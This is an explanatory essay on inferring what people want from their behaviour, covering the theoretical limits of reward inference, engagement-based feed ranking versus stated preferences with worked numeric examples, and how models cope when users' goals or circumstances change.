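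Ng and Russell had already shown that many reward functions fit a person who always acts optimally. An observer can resolve much of that ambiguity by watching the person in different surroundings. But this doesn't reveal the person's planner, meaning how they turn goals into actions. Every candidate pair of planner and reward function makes the same predictions in all surroundings, so a system can't choose between them by testing predictions, the way it could with two habit models that predict different actions.

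The consequences for a system that tries to help could be severe. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the system does, at least one reward function that fits the data would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle would count against the perverse planner and the others if they turned out to be needlessly complicated.

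Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function that fit the person's behavior must contain enough information to reproduce π, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. The indifferent planner needs only π and an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is close to that minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few lines of code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites either.

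At best, simplicity leaves the right explanation roughly tied with the absurd ones. One objection is that people do have goals, so the shortest program for predicting someone may well calculate their behavior from those goals. But a program for the indifferent planner could run the same calculation, keep the resulting policy and discard the goals, and it would be only slightly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the right explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. They mention an experiment in which getting people to think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include many such details, along with judgments about what counts as an error. People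 disagree about those judgments and sometimes change their own.

This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined the right explanation. The earlier results also depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is very short, although they would already need to know that explanation to do so.

People judge each other's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a machine needs some too. Reasonable assumptions rule out absurd explanations, such as that a pantry's owner always does the opposite of what they want, but leave the harder question of whether the owner enjoys Doritos or can't resist them.

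### The easy problem that is still hard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without a formal proof in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and Christiano considers it wide open.

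If a system only has to match a human expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a perfectly accurate model makes the same mistakes as the expert. To do better, the system needs to know which parts of the expert's behavior to keep and which to discard, and Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it determines this.

Ordinary machine learning can't supply a model of human mistakes, because it selects models by how well they predict. Even a table of everything a person would do wouldn't mark which actions were mistakes. Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be any easier than describing all of human behavior. The question of what a person would do if they made no mistakes might not even have a good answer.

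Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. The same seems true of robot arms in shared autonomy, where it is safe enough to treat a user's unsteady joystick movements toward a cup as noise. But a system that designed cities or ran companies would face many choices for which nobody has a good account of the relevant mistakes. The pantry example seems closer to the robot arm than to designing a city, but even there the owner's snacking was hard to interpret.

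A helper may not always need to work out what someone wants. In a comment on Christiano's post, a reader suggests that when a preference is unclear, a system could prioritize the person's ability to choose, even if that means satisfying their preferences less well. The pantry could follow this advice by letting its owner choose the size of the Doritos bags. It would still need some idea of which options the owner cared about keeping.

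### Learning the biases from data

One reply is that a system could learn how people plan, as it learns other things. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their system learned a demonstrator's way of planning without being told which bias the demonstrator had. It represented that way of planning as a *differentiable planner*, which a computer can adjust gradually to fit examples, much as it trains a neural network.

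Learning the planner could lead to a more accurate reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But differentiable planners only approximate good planning, and switching to one from an exact planner lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, systems should combine learning from data with what is already known about human biases.

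Better planners could reduce this loss, since it comes from an engineering limitation. They wouldn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a planner that is free to fit any behavior can fit it with any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that make it possible to infer goals from behavior. One is that people are nearly rational, so the system looks for a planner close to that. The other is that people make the same kinds of mistakes across tasks, so the system can learn how they plan from tasks with known rewards and apply that to the rest. The first assumption would be risky for the pantry, because the nearly rational explanation of a bag opened nine times out of ten is that the owner wants it.

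### Biases that reveal goals

Biases can also make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can head for either of two rewards, with a hole nearby. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so a system can't infer the preference from their behavior. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the reward they value more, so a system that knows about the optimism can tell which one that is.

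The benefit depends on modeling the bias correctly. If the system in this example assumed the person was cautious, it would have to explain the risky move some other way, perhaps by inferring an enormous reward. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational harms the inference more than the bias itself does.

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that even very small biases in the model can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goal if the biases are chosen to do the most damage.

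Rare actions show how this could happen. Suppose the walker takes a certain detour once in 1,000 mornings. With β = 1 per minute, the Boltzmann model infers that the detour is about 6.9 minutes worse than the usual route. If a habit makes the walker take it only once in a million mornings, the inferred difference doubles to 13.8 minutes, even though the walker's behavior has changed on fewer than one morning in a thousand. As the detour becomes rarer, the inferred difference grows without limit.

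Hong and colleagues' other result is more encouraging. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward function is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so halving the model's error halves the largest possible error in the reward function. They checked these results in control tasks with simulated and human data. If the assumptions hold for a particular product, its designers can expect a more accurate model of user error to make the product more helpful, even if that model is never perfect.

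### What people say they want

The pantry could ask its owner about the Doritos. If the owner says they would like to eat fewer, that seems to settle which of the two explanations is right.

Christiano's table already includes the owner's answer, though, because answering a question is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to statements too. A perverse planner could make someone say the opposite of what they want as reliably as it makes them do the opposite. To use the answer as evidence of a goal, the system has to assume that people's statements about their goals tend to be true.

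That is a much weaker assumption than a complete theory of human error, and most people would accept it, but it isn't always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people tend to overlook their own biases. Someone who has just finished a large bag may answer differently from someone who is hungry. The owner might also say they want to eat less because it sounds responsible. A system could allow for this by treating the answer as one more noisy observation, but it would then need an error model for answers as well as actions.

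Combining different kinds of evidence is still useful when their errors have different causes. Impatience affects what the owner does in front of an open bag more than what they buy a week ahead, and a wish to sound responsible affects what they say more than what they do or buy. If the small bags and the stated wish both point to eating less, the designers have better grounds for treating the large bags as the mistake than they would with only one of them.

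In programming, the separate evidence is often stronger, because a written description and tests can show what the code should do. The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments had a description of the missing code, but it didn't mention the security check. They had to infer that the programmer would want one, even though the flawed code nearby suggested otherwise.

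## Recommender systems: what people click and what they say they want

Users don't specify what they want to see before opening a social media feed, so platforms rely mainly on *engagement*, meaning measured interactions with content such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. But users can say afterward whether they wanted to see what the feed showed them, and several research teams have asked them.

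### From predictions to a ranking

In August 2026, X, formerly Twitter, published the ranking code for its For You feed, including the numbers that set how much each kind of engagement counts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, describes the process. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A neural network then makes about sixty predictions for each post, drawing on what the user has engaged with before. These include the probabilities that the user will like the post, reply to it, click on it or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

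score = sum over actions of weight × P(user takes the action)

After some adjustments, such as cutting the scores of strangers' posts by a quarter, the system shows the user about 35 of the highest-scoring posts.

The neural network predicts habits. The weights are the closest thing in the formula to a reward function, but they are constants in a configuration file. The system doesn't infer them from what a particular user is trying to get out of the feed.

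X changes the weights often. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by early December 2026 a like had a weight of 0.708, a click 0.274 and copying the post's link 20. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, and reporting the post −234.

The formula applies these weights to the probability that this particular user will like or report a post, not to the number of likes and reports the post has received. A popular claim in August, when a like had a weight of 0.5, was therefore wrong to say that one report canceled out 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is usually tiny, so they need a large weight to have much effect on the score. For the same reason, the weight of 20 doesn't show that X considers a copied link 28 times as valuable as a like.

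The weights also matter only relative to each other. The penalty for "not interested" grew by 29 percent between August and early December, but the weight of a like grew by 42 percent, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

### A quarrel and a bicycle guide

Suppose the system has to choose between a public quarrel between two strangers and a guide to adjusting bicycle brakes for the top post in a user's feed. The table uses four of X's weights, with probabilities invented for this example.

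| Predicted action | Weight | Quarrel | Bicycle guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Tap "not interested" | −55.72 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| **Score** | | **0.198** | **0.067** |

The quarrel goes first, mainly because the user is five times as likely to click on it.

Suppose the platform asks a sample of users whether posts they saw were worth their time, and trains a model to predict the answers. The model predicts that this user would say yes to the quarrel with a probability of 0.20 and to the bicycle guide with a probability of 0.70. If this prediction replaces the click in the formula, with the same weight of 0.274, the quarrel's score falls to 0.116 and the guide's rises to 0.231, so the guide ranks first. Removing clicks without adding the survey prediction would have left the quarrel ahead, by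 0.061 to 0.040.

Both rankings could be based on accurate predictions, because the user may well click on the quarrel and also say it was a waste of time.

### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, the 2022 paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that introduced the smart pantry, models this kind of user mathematically. It divides the user into two selves, System 1 and System 2, following a common distinction in psychology. System 2 is deliberate and decides whether to use the platform at all. System 1 is impulsive and can keep the user scrolling after System 2 would have stopped.

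In the simplest case, the impulsive self stops after each post with a fixed probability α, so a session lasts 1/α posts on average. Here is a version with made-up numbers. The first post of a session brings news from friends and is worth 6 units to the user. Every later post is worth 1. Each post also takes up time that the user could have spent on something worth 2. A session of *n* posts is then worth

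6 + (*n* − 1) − 2*n* = 5 − *n*

If α is 1/2, the average session has two posts and is worth 3. Suppose the platform finds posts that are harder to stop reading but no better, and α falls to 1/4. The average session then has four posts and is worth 1, so engagement has doubled while the benefit to the user has dropped by two thirds. If α falls to 1/10, the average session has ten posts and is worth −5. The deliberate self should then delete the app, even though the user would have been glad to see two posts a day.

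Engagement can also double because the posts improve. If every later post were worth 4 and the average session had four posts in total, that session would be worth 10. An engineer with only a log of session lengths couldn't tell this improvement from the change that made posts harder to stop reading.

In the model, how often someone opens the app reflects the deliberate self, while the length of each session reflects the impulsive one, so how often they open it may be better evidence of what they deliberately want. But opening an app can also be a habit, like eating popcorn at the cinema.

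A system trained on engagement may also learn more about users' impulses than about their considered preferences. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so training for accurate predictions will tend to favor them. The mechanism is proposed rather than measured, but it can be tested. If it holds, algorithms trained on snap decisions should depart further from what users want than algorithms trained on slower ones.

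### Two algorithms on Facebook

Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this expectation in *Automating Automaticity* by comparing two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed ranks posts from the user's friends by predicting whether the user will engage with each post. People You May Know suggests new friends by predicting whom the user will connect with. People react to posts quickly and without much thought, but they usually consider for a moment whether to add someone as a friend.

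The researchers focused on bias against other social groups because psychologists have found that this bias tends to be stronger when people act automatically. A user may not notice a pattern in which friends' posts they scroll past, but a model trained on those choices will learn it.

The audit found this bias in News Feed. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the feed ranked posts by Black friends systematically lower for white users in the United States, and the reverse was true for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends much lower for Hindu users. Since people often read only the first few posts, a user could befriend someone from another group and then rarely see what they wrote. The researchers detected no such bias in People You May Know, which learns from the more deliberate choice. In a laboratory experiment they also ran, algorithms trained on more automatic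 choices were again more biased.

The two Facebook algorithms differ in the candidates they draw on as well as in how carefully people choose, which weakens the comparison. A friend from another group may on average be a more distant friend, whose posts the user would rank lower even when choosing deliberately. The laboratory experiment helps with this problem because the researchers could vary how automatic the choice was while keeping the task the same. The friend suggestions may also have been biased even though no bias was detected.

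### What Twitter users said about their timelines

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues recruited about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected posts from the top of each person's personalized timeline, along with posts that person would have seen if Twitter had shown the newest posts from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

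Sixty-two percent of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of those in the chronological timeline. Participants said that the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement was therefore some evidence of what Twitter's users wanted, but poor evidence of what they wanted on politics.

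The researchers also sorted the collected posts by how much each participant said they wanted to see them. The top of this third timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the top of the engagement-based one. But it may have strengthened echo chambers, because people tend to say they want posts from their own side. A feed based on what people say they want can satisfy each user and still have effects that many people would regret.

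The researchers built this third timeline from answers they had already gathered, so nobody used it. A live feed ranked this way would also affect what people wrote and whom they followed. X has since replaced the ranking system that Milli and colleagues studied, so the percentages describe Twitter in 2023.

### Recommending what people wish they wanted

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of a real-time recommender in an experiment with 6,488 participants. One version was tailored to each person's actual preferences and the other to their ideal preferences, meaning what they said they would like to prefer.

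People clicked somewhat less on recommendations based on their ideals, but they felt better off and were more likely to consider their time well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service, more inclined to use it again, and more convinced that the company had their interests at heart. If the company had chosen between the two versions by clicks, it would have kept the one that users valued less.

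However, the outcomes in this experiment were self-reported. Someone who has just told a recommender that they want to be better informed may feel good about seeing serious articles, whether or not they learn anything. The experiment also can't show how people would feel after months of recommendations that matched their ideals, and some might tire of them and switch to a service that shows more arguments.

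### Predicting one's own film ratings

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) tested how well people can predict what they will like. It used data from MovieLens, a noncommercial site whose members rate films from half a star to five stars. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site's homepage prompted members to say whether they had seen a particular film. Those who said no could then predict how they would rate it and say how sure they were.

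In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day after predicting the rating, typically about two months later. Chen and colleagues compared the members' predictions with MovieLens's own and with those of three recommenders they built using up to 33 million ratings. The first, *matrix factorization*, describes each member and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the two lists match. The second, an *item-neighborhood* model, relies on how the member rated similar films. The third combined all the other forecasts with facts about the film and the member.

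| Source of the prediction | Correlation with later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 66% |
| Item neighborhood | 0.56 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 56% |

Members' predictions were off by 0.61 stars on average, and the best recommender's by 0.72. Members were also accurate at the extremes of the scale. Films they expected to give half a star got 0.7 stars on average, and those they expected to give five stars got 4.5.

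The two columns of the table measure different abilities. The correlation covers all 551 ratings at once, so a forecaster gets credit for knowing that one member is generous and another is hard to please. That knowledge doesn't help decide which film to show a particular member first. Always forecasting a member's own average rating gives a correlation of 0.31 with the later ratings, but it can't rank that member's films. The second column measures how well a forecaster ranks films for the same member, using pairs of films that the member later rated differently.

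On this second measure, Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between the recommenders they trained and the members themselves. The comparison included only 77 members, so members may still be somewhat better. But they may be worse over longer periods. Among films rated at least 90 days after the prediction, members ordered 56 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 66 percent for matrix factorization and 73 percent for the item-neighborhood model, although only 27 members had enough films for this test.

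Members' predictions reflected more than how generously they rate and which films are popular. Chen and colleagues subtracted from each rating what the member's and the film's average ratings would predict. Members' predictions still had a correlation of 0.63 with the remainder, compared with 0.47 for the best recommender. Adding the member's prediction to all the information the recommenders used reduced the average squared error by 26 percent.

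People might remember their prediction and rate the film to match. To check this, the researchers used 238 cases in which a member claimed not to have seen a film but had rated it at least a month before, and typically about four years before. The new predictions couldn't have influenced those old ratings, yet the two had a correlation of 0.67. The recommenders did as well or slightly better on these films, at 0.69 to 0.73. Most were well-known older films, and the members had rated a great many others, so the recommenders had plenty of data. Where a film had few ratings, members predicted much better than matrix factorization, with correlations of 0.65 versus 0.41.

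The study is sometimes relevant to engagement only by analogy, because a star rating is already a considered judgment. All the forecasters were predicting how members would rate a film, and none of the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained learned from clicks. The results do show that people know things about their own taste that even a long record of their ratings leaves out. For example, they may have disliked the trailer or heard about the film from a friend they trust.

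### When stated wants are a poor guide

It is easier for people to know whether they will enjoy a film than to know what they want from a feed. They can check a prediction of four stars for a comedy within two hours by watching it, but they may never find out whether they meant it when they said they wanted to read more about foreign policy.

People also describe themselves as they would like to be. This is less of a problem if the aim is to help them become that person. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, or spontaneous wants, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who is trying to quit has a first-order desire for a cigarette and a second-order desire not to want one. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behavior that reveals little about those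 desires.

But people may not have second-order desires until a survey asks about them. Brown accepts evidence from psychology that people form some preferences only when somebody asks. In Brown's example, a colleague asks a lawyer whether she always saw herself in her career, and the lawyer starts to resent it and realizes that she wants to paint. A survey about a feed could also lead people to form desires, and a differently worded question might produce a different answer. Brown replies that people still have to understand themselves to form desires that suit them, and that questions from others can help them do so.

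There is also evidence that people are bad at predicting their own enjoyment. In a 2009 experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, people who knew only how a stranger had reacted to an event predicted their own enjoyment better than people who knew what the event would involve. Recommenders based on other people's ratings use a similar idea. The MovieLens results are evidence against a general inability to predict enjoyment, at least for films. But members tended to be too optimistic when they were most sure of a prediction. For the same predicted rating, the actual rating was 0.4 stars lower when they were completely sure than when they were least sure.

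The more practical problem is that few people answer. MovieLens showed its prompt about 3 million times, and 98.8 percent of the prompts got no response. Only 3,200 of the 22,382 members who saw a prompt ever made a prediction about a film they hadn't seen. Those 3,200 may know their own taste better than the other members do, or they may care more about films.

The predictions that researchers could check were not typical of all the predictions members made. Members later rated 10.2 percent of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they expected to give one. To correct for this, Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of prediction that members rarely followed with a rating, and the members' advantage remained. This adjustment can't correct for the people who never answered.

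### A business that wants engagement

A platform may rank posts by engagement because it sells advertising, and more viewing means more advertisements. Nobody designed such a system to infer what users want, so it hasn't failed at that. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that if the aim is to maximize engagement, then predicting engagement is the right approach and there is no inversion problem. A better model of the user's goals wouldn't change this kind of feed, and might help the platform keep people scrolling against their own wishes.

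Few platforms describe their aim that way. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, wants a system that people like, trust and feel is fair. If that is the aim, engagement is a substitute for it, and it makes sense to ask how good a substitute it is.

The formulas suggest mixed aims. Brown reproduces a simplified one that adds points for likes, comments, shares and viewing time, but subtracts 7 times the probability that a post is low-quality news and 10 times the probability that it is clickbait. The designers evidently expected engagement alone to favor posts they didn't want to promote. They could have subtracted these points for the users' sake, to please advertisers, or to keep users from leaving in the long run, and the formula would be the same in each case.

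Long-term revenue might give a company a reason to infer users' goals. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people were willing to pay more for the version they clicked on less. In the two-selves model, a platform that makes its posts too hard to stop reading loses the user altogether. Until then, though, each extra minute brings in money, so a company that looks only at this quarter's results would have little reason to stop.

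### Surveys and slower signals

A platform can survey a small sample of users about some posts and train a model to predict the answers it didn't collect, as in the bicycle example. X's code already has a place for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed.

The MovieLens data give some idea of how much information a platform would lose by inferring members' predictions instead of asking for them. Chen and colleagues trained a model to infer these predictions from everything the recommenders knew, and it explained 31 percent of the variation. The part of the predictions that the model explained had a correlation of 0.57 with the later ratings, but the part it missed still had a correlation of 0.44. A member's earlier answers about other films were no substitute for an answer about the film in question either. A platform that can ask only a few questions would therefore do best to ask about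 items it is about to recommend, especially those with few ratings.

Another remedy is to learn from behavior that takes more thought. The contrast between Facebook's two algorithms suggests that adding a friend is better evidence of what a user wants than reacting to a post. X weights replies and copied links more heavily than likes, mainly because they are rare, according to its code, but perhaps also because they take more effort.

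Authors adapt to such weights, though. A post that ends by asking readers to copy the link can collect that highly weighted signal without being more useful to them. Mick reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that its documentation describes a score that omits predicted replies for posts with the reply label. One switch isn't in the public code, so X may not have turned this on yet. Every signal that a platform rewards probably needs similar protection.

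Negative feedback also takes a deliberate tap, and it could change the order in the two-post example. If the predicted probability of "not interested" rose from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 for the quarrel, the quarrel's score would drop from 0.198 to 0.031, below the bicycle guide's 0.067. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, which discussed an earlier release of the code, advised users to spend some time teaching the algorithm what they don't want, but argued that more explicit controls would be far better.

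### How far ahead a user has to look

Users can also try to steer a feed by choosing what to engage with. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows when this is worth the effort, building on the two-selves model. The deliberate self decides whether to accept each recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the user then stays. The platform knows how different types of user behave, and it updates its belief about this user's type after each acceptance or refusal. It recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

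In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose they listen to ten songs in a row after accepting a recommendation for the singer and to four after accepting one for calm music. If they accept everything, the platform will always recommend the singer. To make calm music the better choice for the platform, they have to accept the singer less than 40 percent of the time, because at 40 percent the singer would average 0.4 × 10 = 4 songs per recommendation, the same as calm music.

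The user enjoys the singer too, so refusing means giving up some enjoyment. Suppose a recommendation of the singer is worth 1 to the user and calm music is worth 3, and the platform switches after five refusals. (In the full model, the number depends on how other users behave, because the platform has to distinguish this user from fans who do want the singer.) Over the next seven recommendations, accepting the singer every time is worth 7, while refusing five times and then getting calm music twice is worth 6. Over eight recommendations, accepting is worth 8 and refusing is worth 9. The user will therefore steer the platform if they look at least eight recommendations ahead, and otherwise accept the singer.

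Shirali proved that a threshold of this kind exists for each type of user in the model. Users who look further ahead than the threshold can align the recommendations with their interests, while the platform in effect aligns other users' behavior with its own interests. The threshold can be high, which puts a considerable burden on users.

A signal that takes a little effort to send can lower it a lot. Suppose the platform adds a button that only shows that the user would rather have something else, and pressing it takes half a unit of effort. The user can listen to the singer and press the button, for a value of 0.5. If the platform switches at once, the next recommendation is worth 3, so the user comes out ahead after two recommendations. The effort makes the signal believable, because a fan who wanted the singer would have no reason to press the button.

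The model leaves out a lot. Its main results cover only two kinds of content, and it assumes that the user's intentions stay fixed throughout a session and that the platform correctly works out how each type of user behaves. A real user who taps "not interested" doesn't know how many taps it will take to change the recommendations, or whether the taps have any effect, which makes it harder to judge whether steering is worth the effort.

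### Telling the feed what to show

Some recent controls let users state what they want instead of signaling it through their behavior. In December 2025, Instagram began showing people the topics it had inferred they liked in Reels, its feed of short videos, and letting them ask for more or less of a topic. In February 2026, Meta began letting users of Threads, its text-based network, make such requests in their own words. A user writes a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and the feed adjusts for three days.

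*MySky*, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets users control where posts come from and how the feed ranks them. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), written by the feed's creators, describes the sliders in its settings panel. A user can set how much of the feed comes from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics the user has liked before, and popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. The feed then scores each post on how likely the user is to engage with it and how constructive it is, and the user chooses how much each score counts.

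Suppose the quarrel scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, and the bicycle guide scores 0.4 and 0.7. If the feed averages the two scores, the guide ranks first, with 0.55 to the quarrel's 0.45. A user who moves all the weight to engagement will see the quarrel first. MySky still uses habit prediction to estimate engagement, but the user decides how much weight the prediction gets.

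The sliders cover only the qualities the designers thought of, just as a robot with a fixed set of goals can help only with those goals. A user who wants posts that are funny but not cruel has no slider for that. Users can ask for anything in a written request, but the system then has to guess what they mean. For example, a user who asks for "more posts about cycling" could want race results or repairs.

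Controls also help only the people who use them. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, and they had sought out a feed with adjustable settings. Most people on a large platform never made that choice, and DiResta and Kramer stress how powerful default settings are. If a user never opens the settings, the designers still decide how much a click counts.

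## Drift: when the user or the circumstances change

Suppose the smart pantry's log shows that its owner eats a bag of Doritos a day. Perhaps only the owner's circumstances have changed, and they now work from home and eat there what they used to eat at the office. Perhaps their goal has changed, and they decided last month to give up Doritos but still open a bag every evening out of habit. Or the pantry may have changed what they want, because they didn't much like Doritos until it began to stock large bags. The log could look the same in all three cases, but the owner needs different help in each.

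### Same goals, new circumstances

In the spring of 2020, governments ordered people to stay at home, creating conditions that were missing from many forecasting models' data. Most households still wanted the same things as in February, such as a warm home and dinner, but they did different things to get them.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how the lockdown affected forecasts of electricity demand. Their standard model, trained on data from January 2012 to August 2019, used the calendar, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. From September to mid-March, its forecasts were off by 1.39 percent on average. In the month from March 16, as every day's pattern of use came to resemble a Saturday's, the model kept predicting too much demand and its error rose to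 4.83 percent.

Forecasts for California's grid also got worse, going from 1.28 percent too high in April 2019 to 5.39 percent too high in April 2020, according to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Germany's went from 3.51 percent too low to 2.49 percent too high, a smaller error in the opposite direction.

The grocery delivery service Instacart predicts whether a shop will have an item in stock. In *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, Vanian (2020) reports that, by one measure, the accuracy of these predictions fell from 93 to 61 percent beginning in mid-March. Customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were now emptying the shelves. In *How Instacart’s Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, Instacart also mentions supply problems and labor shortages, so changes in shopping habits explain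 only part of the drop.

It isn't always clear whether a user's goal has changed. *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation* (2022) found that nearly all clicks on an Austrian news site during one week in late March 2020 went to articles about COVID-19. The readers' goal had changed if it was to follow politics or sport, but if they wanted to keep up with whatever affected their lives, only the news had changed. A recommender that recorded a lasting interest in viruses might have kept showing readers pandemic stories after they tired of them.

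A goal model can in principle cope with new circumstances, as it did when workers closed the street to the café. In lockdown, though, someone would have had to tell the model that offices and schools had closed, and none of these studies tested such a model. In the French study, Obst and colleagues tried something a little like it by combining the forecasts of several models, including one that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, the Saturday model was off by 6.09 percent in the first month of lockdown. Including it still reduced the combined forecast's error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because its underestimates of demand offset the other models' overestimates.

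They also used information from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. Adjusting the French model by the changes seen in Italy cut its typical error over the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model was off by 6.09 percent, almost twice as much as the standard one.

### Forgetting old data

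Habit predictors usually deal with drift by giving old data less weight. Suppose each evening in the pantry's log counts for 10 percent less than the evening after it. If the weighted share of evenings with an open bag is 0.90 when the owner stops eating Doritos, the estimate falls below 0.5 after six evenings. An unweighted count that starts at 45 out of 50 evenings takes 41 evenings to fall below 0.5.

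The faster predictor is also too sensitive to temporary changes. Its estimate drops to 0.73 if the owner spends two evenings at a friend's house, while the plain count drops only to 0.87.

In the French study, discounting old data reduced the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83 to 3.94 percent. It was also slightly more accurate than the standard model in the calmer months before. A version that could change abruptly on the first day of lockdown reduced the error to 2.73 percent, but Obst and colleagues had to supply the date, which was public knowledge. A pantry's designers couldn't do the same for a diet, because they don't know when its owner starts one.

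Instacart took the simpler course of discarding old data. It cut its model's training data from several weeks of records to ten days at most, accepting a smaller dataset to keep it recent. It also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. Vanian reports that the accuracy measure was back to about 85 percent by June.

### When the goal changes but the routine continues

Giving older data less weight doesn't help if the new data look the same, as with the cinema regulars who kept eating stale popcorn. A habit predictor stays accurate in such a case, but help based on its predictions serves a goal the user has dropped.

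Goal inference can do just as badly. Suppose the walker has given up coffee and now wants to go to the library, but still turns toward the café out of habit. A model that explains actions only by goals and random slips will treat each turn toward the café as more evidence that the café is the goal. To avoid this, its error model would have to include habits, or the walker would have to tell it about the change.

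Once the walker starts going straight, a goal model can infer the new goal, but how quickly depends on whether it allows goals to change. Suppose that after many café mornings, the model's probability for the library is 0.001. With β = 1, each straight move multiplies the odds of library to café by about 7.4. If the model assumes that the goal is fixed, the library's probability passes one half after four straight moves.

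Now suppose the model assumes a 5 percent chance that the walker switches goals before each move. It then adjusts its belief before every update:

P(library before the move) = 0.95 × P(library) + 0.05 × P(café)

This raises the library's probability from 0.001 to 0.051 before the walker has done anything. The first straight move raises it to 0.28 and the second to 0.76.

| Straight moves so far | Library, if the goal is fixed | Library, with a 5% chance of switching |
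|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The difference grows with the length of the record. If the walker first made ten more moves toward the café, the fixed-goal model would need 14 consecutive moves toward the library to favor it. The switching model would still need two, because its probability for the library is never below 5 percent before a move.

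The switching model raises more false alarms than the fixed-goal model. A café-goer whose goal never changes still goes straight by mistake 12 percent of the time. The chance of making this mistake on the next two moves is about 1 in 70, and on the next four about 1 in 5,000. The switching model is also a little worse on ordinary mornings, because after a long run of turns it predicts another with a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for the fixed-goal model. It recovers quickly, though. A single turn after two mistakes brings the probability that the goal is the library back down to 0.28.

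Assuming that switches are rarer reduces false alarms but slows detection. If the assumed chance of a switch is 0.5 percent per move, the model needs three straight moves toward the library to detect one. The right figure depends on how often people change their minds, which the designer has to estimate.

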